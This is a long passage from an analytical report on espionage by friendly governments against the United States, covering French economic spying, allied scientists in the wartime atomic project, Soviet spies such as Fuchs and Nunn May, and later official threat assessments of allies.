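French intelligence also searched travellers' luggage. Unnamed American officials estimated in 1990 that it broke into ten to fifteen rooms a day at large Paris hotels. One American executive found a French businessman holding a photocopy of the executive's own memo, with his handwritten notes in the margin. The Frenchman admitted that a government official had given it to him. Richard Blay, Boeing's director of security, told the senators that hotel searches in France had compromised briefcases "to a great extent". He did not know whether the searches were still going on in 1993.

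Other stories have much weaker support.

| Story | Where it comes from | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones in airline seats | Newsweek's "intelligence sources"; Cohen attributed it to "other accounts" | No named witness and no recovered microphone |
| Interception of Boeing 747-400 test flights to help Airbus | Schweizer's book *Friendly Spies* and the German broadcaster ZDF | Blay asked American intelligence agencies about the book's account, and they were not sure it was true |
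| A French team seeking stealth aircraft technology in 1991 | Schweizer, and American officials who spoke to The Christian Science Monitor | Paris denied it, and the accounts disagree on whether it happened in spring or autumn |
| The French consul in Houston taking executives' rubbish | A guard who noted the van's number plate, according to Carley | The consul said he wanted grass cuttings to fill a hole, and the FBI found no crime |

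The Houston story grew as people repeated it. In Carley's version, a guard saw two men throw bags into a van. Two years later, The Christian Science Monitor said that American agents had photographed the consul searching through the rubbish.

Marc Goldberg, a French engineer, was convicted in a case that Nolan describes in detail. Goldberg worked in Palo Alto, California, for Renaissance Software, a company of just over twenty people that made risk-management programs for banks. In late June 1990 he announced that he was returning to France, then began coming to the office after hours. The company's president set its computers to record what everyone did and locked away the backup tapes. On Sunday 8 July Goldberg copied the company's source code and photocopied papers mostly unrelated to his job. The police arrested him that night at San Francisco airport as he tried to board a flight to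 Paris. He pleaded guilty to two felonies in March 1991, and the judge suspended his one-year jail sentence and ordered 1,000 hours of community service.

It is much less certain that he was stealing for France. Goldberg had come to the United States under a French foreign ministry programme that let graduates work abroad instead of doing military service. The French government paid him throughout his stay, and he sent it monthly reports on Renaissance's products and plans. His previous employer was an American subsidiary of Thomson-CSF, which belonged to a group majority-owned by the French state. After his arrest, the French consulate tried to get the charges dropped, and the embassy approached the State Department. Nolan, whose company sells counterintelligence services, believes this was a state operation. French officials denied any connection. But consulates help citizens in trouble,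 and an engineer changing jobs may steal code for himself.

The monthly reports matter even if Goldberg was stealing for himself, because they gave a friendly government regular news from inside an American company. The young engineer who wrote them may have seen them as just paperwork.

### The 21-page list

In April 1993 American newspapers reported on a French document that listed 49 American companies, 24 financial institutions and six government agencies as intelligence targets. The CIA had obtained a copy, and Doyle got one from a member of Congress. It was stamped "Defense Confidential" but had no date or signature. The Seattle Times used its contents to date it to mid-1989 or 1990, so the document may have preceded the January 1990 agreement between Webster and Silberzahn, or it may have violated that agreement.

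Doyle attributes the list to the DGSE's Department of Economics, Science and Technology. The list ranked targets from one to three, and the top rank generally went to companies that competed with French state-controlled firms. Boeing's airliner business was a top-priority target, and the French wanted to know about its sales, production capacity and current technical problems with the aircraft. Boeing's work on a space station ranked third. General Dynamics received the top rank for rockets that competed with Ariane, the French-led launcher. The DGSE also wanted high-definition television research, the European investment plans of Wall Street banks, and the instructions given to American trade negotiators, which it considered useful even after a meeting had ended.

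The list is evidence of what the DGSE wanted, but it doesn't show what the agency got. At least 12 of the 49 companies told The Seattle Times that they suspected the French had targeted them, but that doesn't show that they lost anything.

Vincent Cannistraro, a retired senior CIA official, thought the whole effort was "mindless". He told Doyle, in *Business spy war erupts between US and France*, that nearly all the information was available in trade and industry publications. The Seattle Times took the opposite view, that most of the items would require covert collection. Cannistraro was probably right about much of the general material on satellites and aircraft, which companies advertise to their customers. But a trade magazine is unlikely to have printed Boeing's unsolved technical problems or a negotiator's instructions. His remark was also about French spying inside the United States,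 and he told Doyle separately that recruiting agents was much more serious than ordinary sharp practice in business.

The CIA warned more than 70 companies and banks, according to Tech Monitor. Hughes Aircraft, which had recently lost a $258 million satellite contract with Arab countries to the French, withdrew from that June's Paris Air Show. The list included one of Hughes's communications satellites, the HS601. The company's chairman called the CIA's warning "the last straw", though the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Cancels Plans to Participate in Air Show* reports that he also said the documents still needed verifying. More than a hundred other American companies still planned to attend.

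The French government first said that nothing in the document showed that one of its offices had released it. A spokesperson then said the facts were out of date, which comes close to admitting that they had once been true. French officials also accused the CIA of looking for new enemies to protect its budget. They noted that the leak came days before the U.S. Army was to choose between an American training helicopter and a French-German one.

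American intelligence sources also gave reason to doubt the claim that the spying was over. They said France had recalled two officials that spring after the FBI caught them seeking information about the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Cannistraro said they could have got the information legitimately.

At the Senate hearing, John Hayden, a Boeing vice-president, rated foreign spying as "maybe a two" on a scale of ten. He had heard the same stories repeatedly in official briefings, and the agencies told Boeing about the list only a week before the press reported it. Lowenthal said that journalists kept bringing him the same three or four cases. Both men rightly objected to treating a handful of incidents as a widespread problem, but Hayden's rating was a guess. Blay, sitting beside him, declined to give a rating because he didn't know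 what was going on.

### The five Americans

In February 1995 the French newspaper Le Monde revealed that France had told five Americans, most of them under diplomatic cover, to leave for spying. The State Department called the story "unwarranted", which the Los Angeles Times considered well short of a denial. The five were officers, or suspected officers, of France's ally the United States, and the people they approached were French.

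James Woolsey, who had just left as director of the CIA, had already justified this kind of work to Congress by saying that the agency looked for foreign companies that were bribing their way into contracts, so that Washington could complain to the government concerned. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans*, a column by a friend of Woolsey's, gives two examples. After the CIA learned that French companies were bribing Brazilian officials over a $1.4 billion radar system for the Amazon, Brazil gave the contract to the American company Raytheon. President Clinton telephoned King Fahd of Saudi Arabia about French bribes, and a $6 billion deal went to Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. The column says the Saudi deal was for warships and missiles, but The Nation's *The Spying Game* says the losing bidder was an Airbus consortium, which better fits the two winners.

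Exposing a bribe is different from stealing a design, because it did not require the CIA to give Raytheon a competitor's technology. A French company that had bribed nobody would have had little to fear. But Raytheon still won the contract, and the Americans in Paris had paid French officials for information about French sales methods.

The defence also doesn't cover everything the CIA was doing in Paris. According to The Nation, its targets included France's positions on film rights, telecommunications and the GATT, the world trade talks of the time. IPS reported that one CIA officer had tried to bribe a France Telecom engineer to explain how to bug French telecommunications. According to a book on the French security service, the DST, a CIA officer also cultivated an adviser to Balladur, the prime minister (described in the Taipei Times, 2003). The adviser passed on France's baseline positions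 in the trade talks before the DST turned him into a double agent. None of this was about bribery by French companies. The French list of 1993 included requests for the same kind of information about American negotiators.

Balladur also had a domestic reason to welcome the story, since he was running for president and a wiretapping scandal was hurting his campaign. Four years later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Friction over 'friendly' spying* reported a new accusation that Washington routinely used intercepted communications to give American companies an advantage. One example was the Brazilian radar contract.

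### What Congress made a crime

The United States had tolerated much of this during the Cold War. Tucker writes that its intelligence agencies kept quiet about economic spying by allies so that the allies would keep spying on the Soviet Union. By 1992 the FBI had replaced its list of hostile countries with one that encouraged agents to pursue any foreign intelligence officer, including those from friendly countries.

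The law was slower to change. California convicted Goldberg in a county court because no federal statute directly covered trade-secret theft, and federal prosecutors had to use laws against fraud or moving stolen property between states. Companies also avoided publicity. GAO testified in 1992 that law-enforcement and intelligence agencies had not dealt adequately with the problem and that Congress might have to legislate. It also criticised the federal government for making matters worse, because the intelligence agencies appeared to want companies to communicate with the government using a weaker encryption standard than the good commercial encryption already available.

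In October 1996 Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act, which makes it a crime to steal, copy, buy or receive a trade secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a company or agent it controls. An individual can get up to 15 years in prison for this, and up to 10 for stealing a trade secret for anyone else's commercial benefit. The Act also covers attempts and conspiracies. The information can be in any form, but its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it must be valuable because others don't know it. Judges must protect the secret during the case, which gives companies less reason to stay silent about a theft.

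The Act applies equally to allies and enemies, and a company largely owned by a foreign state, as Bull was by France, can count as part of that state. The Act does not cover otherwise lawful activity by the U.S. government. It covers conduct abroad only if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone carries out part of the offense in the United States. A French engineer who gave Texas Instruments' papers to a DGSE officer in Nice would probably still fall outside the Act, and a French prosecutor would have little reason to charge someone for helping France.

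## Allied scientists in the wartime atomic project: did they take secrets home?

Unlike the cases of Pollard, Kim and the French company recruits, the atomic project of the Second World War shows how an ally's representatives behave inside a secret American project. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the bomb, and French scientists worked in an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal that received some American results.

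The history of these scientists shows three separate risks of admitting allied insiders. The insiders may put their own government first. They go home with know-how that can't be taken back. Their government may also have vetted them badly, which can let shared secrets reach an enemy.

The fullest account of the French group is a doctoral thesis by Delime (2022), *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945*, which draws on British and American archives, the official British history and the scientists' memoirs and interviews. The scientists were frank about breaking promises, but most of them were speaking decades later, after they had helped France become a nuclear power.

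### Two promises that conflicted

In 1939 Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris was among the first to work out how uranium might sustain a chain reaction, and applied for patents. When France fell in June 1940, two members of the team, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, escaped to Britain with the French stock of heavy water, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. They joined the British atomic project, known as Tube Alloys, which moved much of its reactor research to Montreal at the end of 1942. Three more French scientists, Pierre Auger, Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt, worked there. Most of the other foreigners in the laboratory took British nationality, but the French had always made clear that they would remain French.

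In 1942 the British government signed contracts with Halban and Kowarski that promised France certain rights in the patents. British officials also accepted that Halban could spend part of each year in France after its liberation. They did not tell Washington the full extent of these commitments.

The following year Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which brought the British and American efforts together. According to Brown's *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*, neither country would pass information about the project to third parties or use the bomb without the other's consent. The agreement left Britain's commercial use of the technology to the American president's judgment, but did not forbid a British bomb. France was a third party, so the agreement conflicted with Britain's promise to give France a share in the results.

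### Three minutes with de Gaulle

In July 1944 Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French, was due to spend a few hours in Ottawa. Auger, Guéron and Goldschmidt agreed to break their oaths of secrecy and warn him about the bomb. They asked the Free French delegate in Canada for a private meeting with de Gaulle, without saying why. The delegate allowed only one of them to see de Gaulle, for three minutes. Auger had already left for London, so Guéron went in on 11 July.

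Guéron said that the Americans were developing an extraordinarily powerful uranium weapon, which should be ready within a year and would be used against Japan. He said it would give the United States a great advantage after the war, and that France should resume its own research as soon as possible. He gave no designs or measurements. De Gaulle already knew in general terms that such a weapon might be possible, and Guéron recalled in 1978 telling him only that "it's a quasi-certainty". Even so, this was very valuable to de Gaulle, who would soon have to decide what a ruined country could afford.

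Goldschmidt described the decision in American Archive's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt, 1986* (1986). He said the three men had a "double allegiance" because they had promised secrecy to the British but the Free French had lent them to the project. He thought de Gaulle had told nobody about the warning, and had founded France's atomic energy commission as early as 1945 partly because of it.

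In a memoir that Delime quotes, Goldschmidt gave another reason. The French feared that the Americans would monopolise a discovery to which France had contributed, and they resented the distrust shown to scientists who wanted to keep their nationality. Being treated as potential traitors, he wrote, had helped to "drive us to crime". He had an obvious interest in putting some of the blame on the Americans, but suspicion of an ally's nationals plausibly made those scientists feel they owed the project less.

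The three men committed a serious breach of secrecy, and perhaps of British law. Their actions were not espionage in the Hague Convention's sense, because they had learned about the bomb in jobs that Britain had openly given them. De Gaulle had not asked for the information, and no intelligence officer had directed them to collect it.

Theatrum Belli's *Thèse : Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, a patriotic summary of Delime's thesis, comes closer to describing an intelligence operation. It says that Louis Rapkine, who organised the Free French scientific mission, arranged for Auger and Goldschmidt to work in Chicago laboratories in 1942, and calls this an "infiltration". Goldschmidt worked on plutonium there with the American chemist Glenn Seaborg, and later brought a few micrograms of it to Canada. Rapkine may well have hoped that France would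 benefit, but the Americans knew that Goldschmidt was French, and learning from a willing host is an ordinary purpose of scientific exchanges.

Unlike most spy cases, this one gives some idea of how many insiders stayed silent. Three of the five French scientists took part in the decision to tell de Gaulle. That proportion is alarming, but five people are far too few to give a reliable rate. Their position was also unusual, since Washington had not yet recognised de Gaulle's government and France had no official way to learn what its own scientists were working on. An ally that belonged to the project would not have needed a scientist like Guéron to tell its leader about it.

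### General Groves and the visits to Paris

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic project, let French scientists take part only because the British insisted. According to the history blog Nuclear Secrecy, he tried to limit the damage by keeping them in Canada without access to American data. After Paris was liberated in August 1944, he worried that they would go there and talk to Joliot, who was by then an open member of the Communist Party. Groves also believed that Joliot had collaborated with the Germans, although Joliot had worked in the Resistance.

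Guéron went first, in October. Groves approved the trip but sent an officer to follow him. By his own account, Guéron said nothing to Joliot about his work. On his return he told James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, that the surveillance could have shown very little. He had stayed with a brother-in-law who was a senior official, and had been in the prime minister's residence, where his brother had an office, while the cabinet was meeting. He asked how the Americans could know that he had not gone in and told the ministers everything. Chadwick smiled and replied that the Americans had their means and were satisfied.

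Halban's visit a month later caused a crisis. Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge of the atomic project, wanted to keep Joliot from pressing French claims too early, and feared that Halban would leave the project if London refused him the trip. British officials drew up a list of what he could tell Joliot, including that chain reactions had worked with both graphite and heavy water, and that reactors produced a new element, plutonium, which chemists could separate and which would undergo fission. He was to say nothing about the bomb work at Los Alamos. The American ambassador in London, who was not well informed about the project, agreed by telephone before Washington had answered his request for instructions.

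Halban talked to Joliot almost every day for ten days. He later admitted going beyond the list by discussing corrosion, radiation damage to heavy water, the use of beryllium in detectors and reactor shielding. But he said he had needed "to elaborate only very little".

Groves wrote in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025), that Halban had disclosed "vital information" developed by Americans with American money. The complaint was partly fair, because Joliot had learned which of several expensive approaches worked. But a British minister had authorised most of the disclosure. The main failure was that one ally gave away another's secrets for its own reasons, which screening Halban more carefully would not have prevented.

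American officers then obtained copies of the 1942 contracts, and Groves saw for the first time what Britain had promised France. In January 1945 he recommended that, if Joliot rejected a deal, the four French scientists still in North America be locked up in Canada and allowed to communicate with no one, which would be "the only way to preserve security". Chadwick and another British representative doubted whether this would be legal.

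Groves did not think all four were untrustworthy. A memorandum from that month described Guéron as "a man of very high integrity" who had shown strong loyalty to the project, though he also had undoubted loyalties to France. Groves didn't seem to know that Guéron had already told de Gaulle about the bomb. The honesty of a man like Guéron was a poor guide to what he would do when his loyalties to the project and to his country conflicted.

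The committee overseeing the joint project chose a milder course. Halban left the laboratory on 1 April 1945 and agreed to stay in North America until at least the following January, while the others kept working.

Joliot met Anderson in London that February and said that if America and Britain shut France out, it would have to turn to Russia. Groves thought this gave France bargaining power "out of all proportion" to its early patents. But Goldschmidt argued that neither Joliot nor the French government was preparing to demand anything, and that Anderson had convinced himself a demand was coming. The record of the meeting partly supports both views. Joliot did mention Russia, but only as a distant possibility, and said he would prefer to work with Britain.

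### What the French took home

When Kowarski and Guéron prepared to leave Canada at the end of 1945, the laboratory's British director, John Cockcroft, took a relaxed view of their oaths. When Kowarski asked what he could carry to France, Cockcroft ruled out written documents but said that a pocketbook with a few words to help his memory would hardly count as one. Guéron took home a school exercise book with more than a hundred pages of data and diagrams on the chemistry of uranium and the effects of radiation on metals. In January 1946, when Kowarski was in Britain on his way home, Cockcroft sent him to inspect a factory that made uranium metal. Kowarski understood that the real purpose was to let him learn how the British did it.

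Cockcroft also wrote to both men that they would probably be able to use in France what they had learned. On 31 January he withdrew the permission, and five days later Anderson reminded them that their promise not to disclose information still held. By then they had left Canada, and withdrawing permission could not take away their knowledge.

Groves faced a harder choice with Goldschmidt, who would learn more about extracting plutonium if he stayed in Canada and would take what he already knew with him if he left. Groves had him dismissed in January 1946 and told him he could have stayed only by promising to remain in North America for five years and to cut his ties with the French government and French research. Few scientists who intended to return home would accept such terms.

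The French atomic energy commission had been founded the previous October. Kowarski directed its scientific services, while Guéron and Goldschmidt each ran a chemistry department. Guéron later described the three of them as the people who knew, "and therefore the people who could do it". On 15 December 1948 they started France's first reactor, ZOE, which closely resembled the one Kowarski's team had built in Canada. Groves had predicted that the French would need fifteen years.

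Their knowledge was not enough by itself. The commission first planned a more powerful reactor fuelled with uranium metal, but switched to uranium oxide because French industry made so little progress with the metal. In Cohen's *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (1993), Goldschmidt said the whole programme would have come three years later without heavy water from Norway. France also had eight tons of uranium that it had borrowed from the Belgians before the war and hidden from the Germans. In August 1945 the United States had also published an official report on how it had developed the bomb, which gave every government much of the basic science.

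The link to the French bomb, first tested in 1960, is even weaker. Goldschmidt told American Archive that a French bomb had been out of the question until geologists found uranium in France at the end of 1948. French governments then had to pay for plutonium production, and the humiliation of the Suez crisis in 1956 helped overcome their doubts about a weapon. The wartime scientists probably saved France some years on the reactor and on plutonium chemistry, but nobody can say exactly how many.

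Some of the knowledge they took home also came from their own work. Groves had excluded plutonium chemistry from the exchange with Montreal, so Goldschmidt's group developed its own method of extracting plutonium, using only a few milligrams from the Americans. Withholding documents from able scientists doesn't always stop them from solving the same problem themselves.

### The British took home more, with permission

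About fifteen British scientists were at Los Alamos by the end of 1943, and others worked on separating the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. Chadwick took the best people out of British laboratories to place them throughout the American effort. Delime quotes Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, who wrote that Chadwick knew the scientists were learning far more than they were contributing.

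Britain used that knowledge to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. William Penney, who led the work, had been at Los Alamos. This was neither spying nor a breach of the Quebec Agreement. The United States had let British scientists in because it wanted their help, and accepted that they would learn from the work. However, Groves kept them out of some areas. Even Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, was not shown the plutonium reactors at Hanford when he toured American sites in 1944.

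The British and French cases therefore differ in whether anyone broke a promise, but much less in what the United States could do afterwards. In both, a government gained people who knew how to do things it would otherwise have had to work out for itself. If Washington had wanted to prevent a British bomb, it would have had to make that decision before the scientists arrived in Los Alamos.

### Fuchs and Nunn May

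Two men whom Britain had brought into the project were passing secrets to the Soviet Union while American security officers were following the French around Paris. One was Klaus Fuchs, a communist refugee from Germany who became a British citizen in 1942. He began spying in Britain in 1941, continued in the United States, and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb while working at Los Alamos. He confessed in 1950 and was sentenced to fourteen years in prison.

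John Lansdale ran a partly secret group of investigators that answered to Groves and bypassed the usual army chain of command, according to a counterintelligence history published by FAS. For members of the British mission, however, the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that it had checked them. MI5, Britain's security service, had cleared Fuchs despite receiving a report in 1934 that he was a communist. The report came from the German consulate, and a warning from Nazi officials about a refugee was easy to dismiss. Officials in Washington had no chance to assess it themselves.

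Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, had access to valuable material even though he did not work at Los Alamos. On 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, he gave his Soviet contact a platinum capsule holding 160 micrograms of uranium-233, a rare form of uranium that can undergo fission. The contact left for Moscow at once. The sample came from Guéron's supply, and someone had added ordinary uranium to the remainder to hide the theft. Guéron had to report the loss to Cockcroft, who by then knew about Nunn May and cleared Guéron of blame.

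The British caught Nunn May only after Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected on 5 September with about a hundred stolen documents. Some of them implicated Nunn May, and British police arrested him early in 1946. He spent more than six years in prison. Delime names a third scientist, the Italian-born physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, who also worked in Montreal and moved to the Soviet Union in 1950. The public evidence that Pontecorvo passed on secrets is much weaker.

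Fuchs and Nunn May caused a different kind of onward leak from Halban's trip. Neither was acting for Britain, and the British government was as much a victim as the American one. An ally can therefore be completely loyal and still bring a hostile spy into the project. The United States could have reduced this risk by reviewing the files behind British clearances or by repeating the checks itself.

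American vetting did not guarantee loyalty either. Theodore Hall, an American physicist whom the project's own security staff had accepted, arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 aged 18. Later that year he volunteered information about the bomb to the Soviets. Prosecutors never charged him. Excluding all foreigners from Los Alamos would have kept Fuchs out, but Moscow would still have had a source there.

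### The McMahon Act

British leaders expected the partnership to continue. In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt had initialled a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that promised full collaboration after the defeat of Japan unless both governments agreed to end it. But the note did not legally bind the United States. Roosevelt's copy was also misfiled, so after he died the following April, his officials had to ask the British for a copy.

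The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, ended most of the cooperation. It barred the government from giving other countries secret information about nuclear weapons and materials, with no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress had never seen the wartime agreements. Nunn May's arrest came while Congress was debating the bill, and it helped those who wanted stricter secrecy. Fuchs's spying can't have influenced the law, since he was exposed four years later.

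The Act stopped further visits and document sharing, but it could not take back what Britain had learned or undo the spying. The British tested an atomic bomb six years later. In 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress amended the law and nuclear cooperation resumed.

The United States treated France differently. Eisenhower offered NATO countries submarine reactor technology in December 1957, but according to Goldschmidt, a congressional committee rejected an agreement with France after hearing that the information would be passed on to Russia. His interviewer for American Archive noted that by then the British had had at least five major spies and the French none. The United States sold France enriched uranium for its submarine, but the French had to design the reactor themselves, and they had one by 1964. Goldschmidt called the refusal the greatest service anyone could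 have done the French, because their engineers learned to build the type of reactor that later supplied most of the country's electricity.

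## How common allied spying is, and how much goes unseen

The cases of Pollard, Kim, the French company recruits and the wartime scientists show how friendly governments get American secrets, but not how often. Knowing how often would require a count of cases for each country, and only fragments of such a count are public. The broadest is the statement on five allies that GAO gave the Senate intelligence committee in February 1996.

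### Countries A to E

GAO had been studying how the Pentagon protects secrets at American defence companies with foreign owners. It took its account of the spying from the FBI, the intelligence agencies and a classified 1994 government report. The testimony therefore reflects what American counterintelligence believed, which GAO's auditors had not checked themselves.

According to one intelligence agency, Country A ran the most aggressive espionage operation of any American ally. It wanted classified military information and sensitive military technology, partly for its own arms industry. It also wanted material to sell or trade to other countries for money, political alliances or other sources of weapons. Its scientific intelligence organisation had paid a US government employee for classified military documents, and the authorities had caught several of its citizens in the United States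 stealing technology for making artillery gun tubes.

GAO's other six examples for Country A are less definite. They include the alleged theft of plans for a classified reconnaissance system, a company's suspected monitoring of a Pentagon telecommunications system, and interest in missile test data and software for aircraft warning systems. GAO did not say how many of these efforts succeeded.

Country B began a "massive" espionage effort in the 1960s and directed more of it at economic targets as the Cold War wound down. It sought technology rather than American war plans. Its leaders thought the country had to make its own weapons, but its armed forces bought too few to keep the factories going, so it had to export arms in competition with American ones. In the late 1980s its intelligence service recruited agents at the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms, apparently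 to help a struggling company at home. Country B's companies also tried to buy some of the American firms whose technology they wanted, and sometimes succeeded.

Country C had much the same aims, but its intelligence service did less for industry. In GAO's one example, from the late 1980s, the service helped a company obtain technology for work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme.

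Country D had no official foreign intelligence service, but its companies collected information abroad for their own purposes, and the government obtained much of it, occasionally including classified foreign documents. The companies' employees had been "quite successful" in cultivating Americans with access to secrets. Investigators looked into firms that sought propulsion technology, including torpedo motors and a rocket fuel made of slushy hydrogen, and tried to export it through intermediaries.

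GAO withheld the names of all five countries. When the Federation of American Scientists posted GAO's testimony online, it added a note listing the rumoured identifications: Israel for A, France for B, Germany for C, Japan for D, and two question marks for E. No official source has confirmed the list, but some of it fits known events. Country A's paid employee sounds like Pollard, and Country B's recruits sound like the ones who took secrets from IBM and Texas Instruments for Bull. Japan is a natural guess for Country D, which has powerful companies and no foreign intelligence service. Almost nothing in the testimony points specifically to Germany as Country C.

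If the guesses are right, GAO's strongest examples are cases the public already knew about, and adding them to the public cases would count them twice. GAO also described an investigation into citizens of Country A for passing aerospace designs to unauthorised researchers, and described one for Country D in nearly the same words. These may have been two investigations or a single one involving both countries.

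Intelligence officials had no sign that Country E's service was targeting the United States. In 1991 the service had considered "semi-overt" collection, with more senior officers in Washington. GAO took this to mean drawing more information out of officials and businesspeople in conversation. American officials worried about technology that had already reached Country E, which they expected to be diverted to countries to which the United States would not sell. Large losses had come to light in the early 1990s. Country E had only a small government staff responsible for security in industry, and it was often overruled when its rules interfered with business. One intelligence agency thought that ending the diversion would take years.

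Country E matters most for onward leaks, because American secrets could get out through it even if its government had no interest in obtaining them. Its record on spying would have given Washington no reason to exclude it from a joint project. A better test would have been whether its security officials could overrule its companies.

### Americans who spied

Herbig's study of 209 Americans, drawn from a database kept by PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre, is the best public count of individual spies. Besides people who were convicted, it includes people who defected, killed themselves before trial or received immunity, if there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to. It also includes some who leaked to the press, broke export laws or acted as unregistered foreign agents. About a fifth of those who began after 1990 did something other than classic espionage, which Herbig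 defines as passing controlled national security information to a foreign government.

Of the 209, 68 began between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s and 67 between 1990 and 2015. The first two groups mainly supplied the Soviet Union and Russia, while the third supplied a wider range of countries. Herbig charts the recipients by region, which can't give a total for allies because a region such as the Middle East contains both friendly and hostile governments.

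Several lesser-known Americans gave secrets to friendly countries.

| Person | Recipient | Year exposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Petersen, NSA analyst | Netherlands | 1954 | Seven-year prison sentence |
| Steven Lalas, State Department communications officer in Athens | Greece | 1993 | Fourteen-year prison sentence |
| Michael Schwartz, Navy officer posted to Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | 1995 | Discharge from the Navy without a court martial |
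| Leandro Aragoncillo, FBI analyst who had worked in the vice president's office | Philippine politicians | 2005 | Ten-year prison sentence |
| Ben-Ami Kadish, retired Army engineer | Israel | 2008 | $50,000 fine and no prison term |

Aragoncillo fits least well, because he mostly supplied opponents of the then Philippine government, including a former president. Including him and adding Pollard and Kim still gives only seven people, which would be about 3% of Herbig's 209. The true share is higher, because the table is only a selection, but reaching 10% would take another fourteen people. Herbig's figures also stop before Jonathan Toebbe and Nathan Laatsch were arrested over offers of secrets to friendly governments.

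Kadish's case shows how long allied spying can stay hidden. He lent Israel classified documents from an Army weapons research centre in New Jersey between 1979 and 1985, and prosecutors said he had the same handler as Pollard. Although American investigators questioned Pollard at length after 1985 and knew who the handler was, they did not arrest Kadish until 2008.

PERSEREC's list has grown for the same reason. It had 117 names in 1992, 150 in 2002 and 173 in 2008. Herbig then added 36, some of whom had begun spying long before but had only recently come to light. She writes that there are "undoubtedly" more cases that the government has not made public, and still more that it has not discovered.

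The database is also limited to Americans, so it leaves out Captain Baek, the South Korean attaché who handled Kim, and the French employees who informed on IBM. Jules Guéron, who told de Gaulle about the atomic bomb, would not qualify either. So its counts don't measure how often allied insiders pass on secrets.

They also do not cover interception. The US government's *Annual Report to Congress on Foreign Economic Collection and Industrial Espionage* (1995), drafted by the National Counterintelligence Center, attributed the largest part of American companies' losses to technical methods such as tapping telephone lines and breaking into computers. The centre added that the government had no formal way to measure the total loss.

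### The 2026 rating of Israel

The latest official judgment on any ally is the Defense Intelligence Agency's "critical" rating of Israel, which NBC News reported in June 2026. NBC's sources described a seven-page assessment that mentioned several incidents (Edelson, 2026, *US raises Israeli espionage threat level, citing concerns over intelligence gathering*). The sources thought Israel's recent efforts went far beyond what intelligence services normally expect of one another, but did not know whether a particular incident had prompted the higher rating.

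Barnes and Schmitt reported in the New York Times article *Pentagon Sees Growing Espionage Threat from Israel* that the level had previously been "high". The agency drafted its report after American defence personnel in Israel found that someone had secretly installed software on their phones to tap their communications. The report also described older incidents. In 2021 Israeli military intelligence officers were caught planting listening devices at the agency's headquarters. In 2025 officers of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, tried to plant one in a Secret Service vehicle. Incidents became more frequent from late 2024, when the Biden administration was pressing Israel to limit its attacks on Gaza.

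This assessment is separate from the other intelligence reports that Barnes and Schmitt describe, though many summaries combine them. Those reports were about Israeli eavesdropping on American officials, including Steve Witkoff, President Trump's chief negotiator with Iran. The agency's document does not explicitly discuss the negotiations, but Israel had an obvious reason to listen. Edelson notes that two weeks earlier, Israeli security officials had complained that the Trump administration had pushed them aside "completely", so they had to learn about the ceasefire talks from other governments in the region.

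Officials told Barnes and Schmitt that Israel's level was now above that of every other ally and some adversaries. South Korea came closest, with a rating of high in certain situations. An older National Intelligence Estimate ranked Israel's service as the third most aggressive against the United States, according to a document leaked by Edward Snowden and cited by DW. The two judgments agree, but they may rest partly on the same evidence.

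Israel's embassy in Washington said that Israel "does not gather intelligence on American entities, let alone U.S. government officials". The embassy called claims to the contrary misinformed or politically motivated, according to the fuller statement in The Jerusalem Post's *US raises threat level for Israeli espionage to highest ever*. A White House official said the story was false and came from someone who did not know what was going on. The Pentagon declined to comment.

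The embassy's denial is so sweeping that it is hard to believe. American officials told Barnes and Schmitt that each country had long known about and tolerated the other's spying. But the public has seen neither the assessment nor the phones, and all the detailed claims come from anonymous sources.

If the account of the 2021 incident is accurate, it may be the nearest recent parallel to a dishonest allied insider, because foreign officers normally need an invitation to enter a Pentagon intelligence agency's headquarters. However, they would have abused a visit rather than a job that gave them access to the secrets.

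The United States had not ended cooperation over such incidents. When the story appeared, Israeli officers were working beside Americans at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. At a joint centre in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, one floor was reserved for Americans and another for Israelis. The two governments evidently thought they could work together even though each assumed the other might eavesdrop.

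### Reasons to discount the warnings

Counterintelligence agencies have budgets to defend. The National Counterintelligence Center's 1995 report to Congress described the danger from allies and, among its options, suggested more money and staff to deal with it. The report also called for more aggressive collection against the intelligence services of traditional allies. Self-interest does not make the agencies wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to evidence such as a named agent or a recovered device than to a general description of a threat.

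Threat ratings also combine a country's ability to spy with its intent. AFP's *Pentagon raises threat of Israeli spying to ‘critical’* (2026) reports that the wording NBC quoted concerned Israel's "ability" to use human spies and technical collection. Israel's services are very capable, as is Britain's signals intelligence agency, so Israel would score highly on ability even in a year when it spied little. But the same reports mention actual attempts and a recent increase in them, which ability alone would not explain.

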